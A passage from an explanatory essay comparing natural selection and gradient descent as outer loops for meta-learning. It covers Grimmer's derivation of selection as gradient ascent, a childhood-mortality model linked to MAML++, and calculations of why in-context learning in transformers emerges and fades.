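Ku and colleagues did not claim that evolution and training work in the same way, so a result about selection may not hold for gradient descent. Whether it holds depends partly on what each outer loop had to build and how that loop changes the learner.

| Case | Outer loop | Inner loop | Learning mechanism | Jump in time | Threshold in task settings | Split across runs |
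|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan, with re-runs | Selection | Random guesses | Supplied | Observed | Not measured | Observed in whether the whole network became innate |
| Paenke and colleagues, smooth slopes | Selection | Steps towards the optimum | Supplied | Absent | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chalmers | Selection | Weight changes after each example | Had to arise | Not measured in single runs | Absent in averages | Not measured |
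| Fernando and colleagues | Selection | Gradient descent | Supplied | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lange and Sprekeler | Gradient descent | Changes in activations | Had to arise | Unclear | Observed | Observed near the threshold |
| Onset in transformers (Olsson, Reddy, Lavie and their colleagues) | Gradient descent | Reading the prompt | Had to arise | Observed for copying | Observed in the amount of data | Observed in one setting |
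| Number of tasks (Raventós and colleagues, Nguyen and Reddy) | Gradient descent | Reading the prompt | Had to arise | Observed | Observed | Observed near the threshold |
| Fading (Singh and colleagues) | Gradient descent | Reading the prompt | Had to arise | Absent in the decline | Not measured | Absent in two seeds |
| Ku and colleagues | Gradient descent | Reading the prompt | Had to arise | Gradual in averages | Observed | Too few seeds |

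The jump in transformers occurs when training completes a circuit for in-context learning. The similar-looking jump in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation marks a different event, since their organisms could learn from the start.

Of the table's selection experiments, only Chalmers's required a learning procedure to arise, and he published averages over runs, so the table has no direct evidence of whether selection builds such a procedure suddenly. The clearest thresholds and splits come from gradient descent, where two strategies earned almost the same reward or took almost the same time to develop.

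### Selection as gradient ascent

The philosopher Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derived conditions under which mutation and selection behave like gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. Suppose each genotype $\phi$ is a list of continuous numbers, such as a network's starting weights, and each organism has one parent. If $P_g(\phi)$ is the distribution of genotypes in generation $g$ and $F(\phi)$ is fitness, the next generation is

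$$P_{g+1}(\phi) \propto \left(F(\phi)\,P_g(\phi)\right) * \mathcal{N}(0, \mu^2 I)$$

Multiplying by $F$ gives fitter genotypes more offspring. The symbol $*$ stands for blurring the result, because mutation adds a random amount with variance $\mu^2$ to every number in the genotype.

Now suppose the genotypes form a bell curve with mean $\phi_g$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the logarithm of fitness is nearly a straight line with slope $k$ across that range. For a single gene, selection gives

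$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\phi-\phi_g)^2}{2\sigma^2} + k\phi\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\phi-\phi_g-\sigma^2 k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is the same bell curve moved by $\sigma^2 k$. With a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 3, the average genotype moves by 0.03. This is a step of gradient ascent on log fitness, with the population's variance as the learning rate.

Mutation adds $\mu^2$ to the variance in every generation, so the population eventually spreads too far for the approximation. Grimmer therefore follows a lineage, a randomly chosen part of the population with a smaller variance. Reducing the variance by $\beta^2$ moves the lineage's average by a random amount $\xi_g$, which also has variance $\beta^2$:

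$$\phi_{g+1} = \phi_g + \sigma_g^2\,\nabla \log F(\phi_g) + \xi_g, \qquad \sigma_{g+1}^2 = \sigma_g^2 + \mu^2 - \beta^2$$

If $\beta$ equals $\mu$, the learning rate stays constant. If the environment changes between generations, the slope changes too, much as it does between batches of training data. The lineage then follows the same equation as stochastic gradient ascent with added noise.

Grimmer (2026) points out in *Direct From Darwin* that a modeller can choose how wide a lineage to follow, down to a single genotype in each generation. A single genotype has zero variance, so the gradient term vanishes and every lineage moves at random. Selection then appears only as differences in how many descendants the lineages leave. Adding up all the lineages, weighted by their accumulated fitness, gives the same population whichever width the modeller chooses. The gradient describes the movement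 of a suitably chosen group, and individual lines of descent need not follow it.

### Where the derivation fails

The approximation requires fitness to vary smoothly across the lineage. Suppose log fitness is $-x^2/2$ and the population is centred at 3. With a variance of 0.01, the simple formula gives a shift of 0.03 towards the peak, close to the exact value of 0.0297. With a variance of 1, the formula puts the population at the peak, but the exact shift is only half that distance. A fuller version of Grimmer's formula is correct in this case because it includes curvature, but it also fails if log fitness has a cliff or an isolated spike within the lineage's range.

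Large mutations make the gradient less useful even if the modeller keeps the lineage narrow, because the random steps have to grow with the mutations. Grimmer showed this on a standard test landscape with a narrow, curving ridge. The approximation required a variance of about 0.000003, but mutation added 0.0001 in each generation. The lineage responded so weakly to selection that it mostly wandered at random.

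Recombination invalidates a different step in Grimmer's derivation. When each organism has one parent, lineages evolve separately and a modeller can add them up at the end, but when organisms have two parents, the offspring depend on which lineages mate. Biologists have gradient formulas for sexual populations, such as Lande's equation from the 1970s, but these track average trait values rather than combinations of genes. The derivation also assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common its genotype is.

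In this theory, the population is so large that chance has no effect on it as a whole, and the noise in a lineage comes only from choosing which part of the population to follow. In a finite population, some genotypes die out by luck. With 100 organisms and a variance of 0.01, sampling alone typically moves the average by 0.01 per generation, twice as far as selection does when the slope is 0.5.

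Hinton and Nowlan's simulation violates most of these conditions because it has a small population, discrete alleles, crossover and abrupt differences in fitness. The derivation therefore doesn't support a prediction about gradient descent based on the simulation's jump.

Training also matches the evolutionary formula imperfectly. Many transformer experiments, including those of Singh and colleagues, use the Adam optimiser, whose momentum keeps weights moving in their recent direction even where the slope is zero. Selection has no such inertia, and Grimmer had to modify Adam to fit the formula. Ordinary training also lacks the particular noise that the formula requires.

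### Childhood mortality and MAML++

MAML's outer loop optimizes the starting weights for performance at the end of learning. MAML++, which Antoniou and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make MAML's training more stable, adds up performance over the whole course of learning. Grimmer's other result is that the same sum follows from a simple model of childhood mortality.

In this model, young birds face $N$ tasks in which they have to identify a predator. A bird that answers wrongly dies with probability $\epsilon$, and those that survive all the tasks reproduce once. The genotype sets a bird's starting weights and learning rule. If $f_n$ is its probability of a wrong answer on task $n$, its fitness is its chance of surviving childhood:

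$$F = \prod_{n=0}^{N-1}(1-\epsilon f_n), \qquad \log F = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\log(1-\epsilon f_n)$$

The sum on the right has the form of the MAML++ objective, with the log probability of surviving each task as the measure of performance.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are ten tasks. One bird fails only the first two, and another fails only the first six. Both identify predators perfectly by the end, so an objective that counts only final performance would score them equally. But the fast learner survives with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the slow one with probability $0.9^6 = 0.53$. Under selection, the fast learner therefore has about 52 percent more offspring on average.

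The equal weighting depends on details of the model. If birds could reproduce after every task, early mistakes would matter more, because they would put more future offspring at risk. If birds were safe during infancy, their earliest mistakes would not count. The model also leaves out the energy that learning consumes, and it assumes that a bird's guesses do not affect what it learns.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks that choose between labels or tokens, corresponds to the same formula when every mistake is fatal. In that case $\epsilon$ is 1 and $\log(1-\epsilon f)$ becomes $\ln p$, where $p = 1-f$ is the probability given to the right answer. The cross-entropy for one answer is $-\ln p$. Language-model training adds up this loss at every position in a text, so a model that picks up a pattern after two examples has a lower total loss than one that needs six. Ordinary pretraining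 resembles MAML++ in this respect, even though nobody designed it as meta-learning.

### Tracing an error to its source

Even when selection and gradient descent move in the same average direction, they arrive at it differently. Gradient descent traces an error back through the network's computation on the prompt. If the network attends to the right picture but copies its label too weakly, the gradient contains separate corrections for the attention and the copying. Selection acts on an organism's number of offspring, a single total that doesn't show which genes helped.

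Grimmer writes the slope of log fitness as two sums, one for the effect of the starting weights and one for that of the learning rule. Both include effects on later performance that pass through every intervening change to the network. In a large enough population, selection follows this slope without anyone calculating it, because genotypes with better starting weights or better learning rules leave more offspring.

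But estimating the slope from success alone is much noisier. Suppose a program adjusts a million weights by testing 1,000 randomly mutated copies, as many as Miconi used for a far smaller network. If the error changes linearly over the range of the mutations, the random part of the estimated step is about 32 times as long as the useful part. Backpropagation gives the exact slope for a batch of prompts, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network on them.

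Reinforcement learning falls between selection and gradient descent. In Lange and Sprekeler's experiment, a gradient could pass through the network's memory but not through the slot machine, so training had to compare the rewards of different actions. This helps explain why a network that stopped exploring could remain stuck.

Selection can succeed where fitness has no slope to follow. Grimmer describes a maze with constant fitness in its corridors and zero fitness at its walls. Mutation gradually spreads a population along the corridors until some members reach the exit, whereas gradient descent without noise would never leave its starting point.

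### Weights that are never reset

Grimmer defines the outer loop as a period of learning, followed by a reset and a change to the starting weights or learning rule. Chalmers's networks had such a reset before every task. A transformer's activations reset with each prompt, but its weights, which play the part of the genotype, persist and also accumulate answers. Training can therefore reduce the error without building a procedure for learning from the prompt. Anand and colleagues partly restored the missing reset by repeatedly erasing embeddings.

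Selection can favour adaptability even without a separate loop to optimize it. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, compare populations by how well their descendants do after several generations of adaptation. Genomes that readily produce fit descendants through mutation have an advantage over those generations. But the argument depends on competition between lineages, and ordinary pretraining has only one set of weights.

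Baldwin's argument also relied on learning to keep a lineage alive until the right variation arose. A network can't go extinct and doesn't need to wait for a mutation. When it mislabels a heron, gradient descent immediately adjusts its weights to make the right label more likely, whether or not the network can read that label from its prompt. In-context learning should therefore matter less for storing an answer in the weights than learning does for evolving an instinct.

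### Two strategies in the same weights

A population can contain both good learners and organisms with fixed behaviour, and selection changes their proportions. In a transformer, both strategies share one set of weights, so every training step can alter both. In Singh and colleagues' small network, they even share a layer.

The two strategies can also interfere with each other before either is fully formed. When in-context learning had nearly formed, the network temporarily became slightly worse at the hybrid strategy that later replaced it. Singh and colleagues saw this setback first in their minimal mathematical model and then in the transformer's loss. They suspect that competition between the strategies causes it, but they don't fully understand it. A model of selection between separate learners and non-learners would leave out this kind of interaction.

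### Costs that training does not count

In Mayley's account, learned behaviour becomes innate because having to learn it lowers fitness, for example by taking time and energy. A standard transformer does the same amount of computation on a prompt whether it copies a label from the context or recalls one from its weights, and the training loss does not include time or energy. This fits Ku and colleagues' suggestion that maintaining in-context learning may carry almost no penalty.

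Researchers can put a strategy at a disadvantage by penalising large weights. When Singh and colleagues penalised only the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. Penalising either the layers that process the pictures or the feed-forward layers reduced the fading. Earlier research had found stored information in feed-forward layers, so penalising them probably made memorising harder. When Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention part of their network more heavily than the part that memorises, in-context learning gradually disappeared. Both results fit Mayley's argument that a strategy's disadvantages affect whether it lasts.

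Fading doesn't require an explicit penalty, though. Singh and colleagues proposed that imperfect matching acts as an implicit one. Attention usually gives some weight to irrelevant parts of the prompt, so a copied answer is rarely completely certain. Cross-entropy still penalises this uncertainty even when every answer is correct.

### How much signal remains for memorising

Mayley's hiding effect implies that a network that copies well should memorise slowly, and the size of the slowdown is easy to calculate. A network computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the right answer's score is the predicted probability minus the target:

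$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = p-1$$

When the network is guessing between two labels, $p$ is 0.5 and the size of the gradient is 0.5. Once copying raises $p$ to 0.99, the size falls to 0.01, so the part of the network that memorises receives a fiftieth of the signal it had before.

The effect on training time can be larger, because the signal keeps shrinking as memorising begins to help. Suppose copying contributes a fixed amount $a$ to the score for the right label, memory contributes $m$, and gradient descent increases $m$ at the rate

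$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{a+m}}$$

The table compares how long memory takes to become strong enough to give the right label a probability of 0.9 by itself.

| Probability from copying alone | Signal when memorising begins | Relative time needed to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 78 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 784 |

Nguyen and Reddy found this slowdown in their simplified model, where memorising proceeds normally until copying forms and then slows sharply. They derived how the error on prompts that require copying should relate to the error on prompts that require memory. Their original transformer followed this prediction closely in runs where in-context learning faded.

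The calculation also helps explain why unreliable prompts favour memorising. Suppose 5 percent of the labels in the prompts are wrong and the network trusts each copied label with probability 0.95. The average signal towards the true label is then

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

This is almost ten times the signal that remains when the prompts are always right and copying reaches 0.99. The difference fits Ku and colleagues' results.

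Singh and colleagues' hybrid strategy did not develop much faster when they blocked in-context learning, which goes against the prediction. Adam may be part of the reason. It divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient, so if all the gradients shrink fiftyfold, the updates can return to nearly their former size. Nguyen and Reddy used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale updates this way. The shared second layer may also have offset the weaker signal.

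A weak signal for memorising can't explain why in-context learning declines. In the calculation, memory and copying both push the score towards the right answer, and nothing weakens copying as memory improves. Nguyen and Reddy's model has the same property. Without a penalty on the copying part, that part keeps getting stronger and in-context learning persists. Yet Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade without a penalty, even when they replaced the handwritten characters with items made from the token embeddings of LLaMA language models. Competition for shared weights could cause such a decline, but it isn't part of the calculation.

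The calculation also starts from a network that can already copy, so it can't explain why in-context learning comes before stored answers in some tasks and after them in others.
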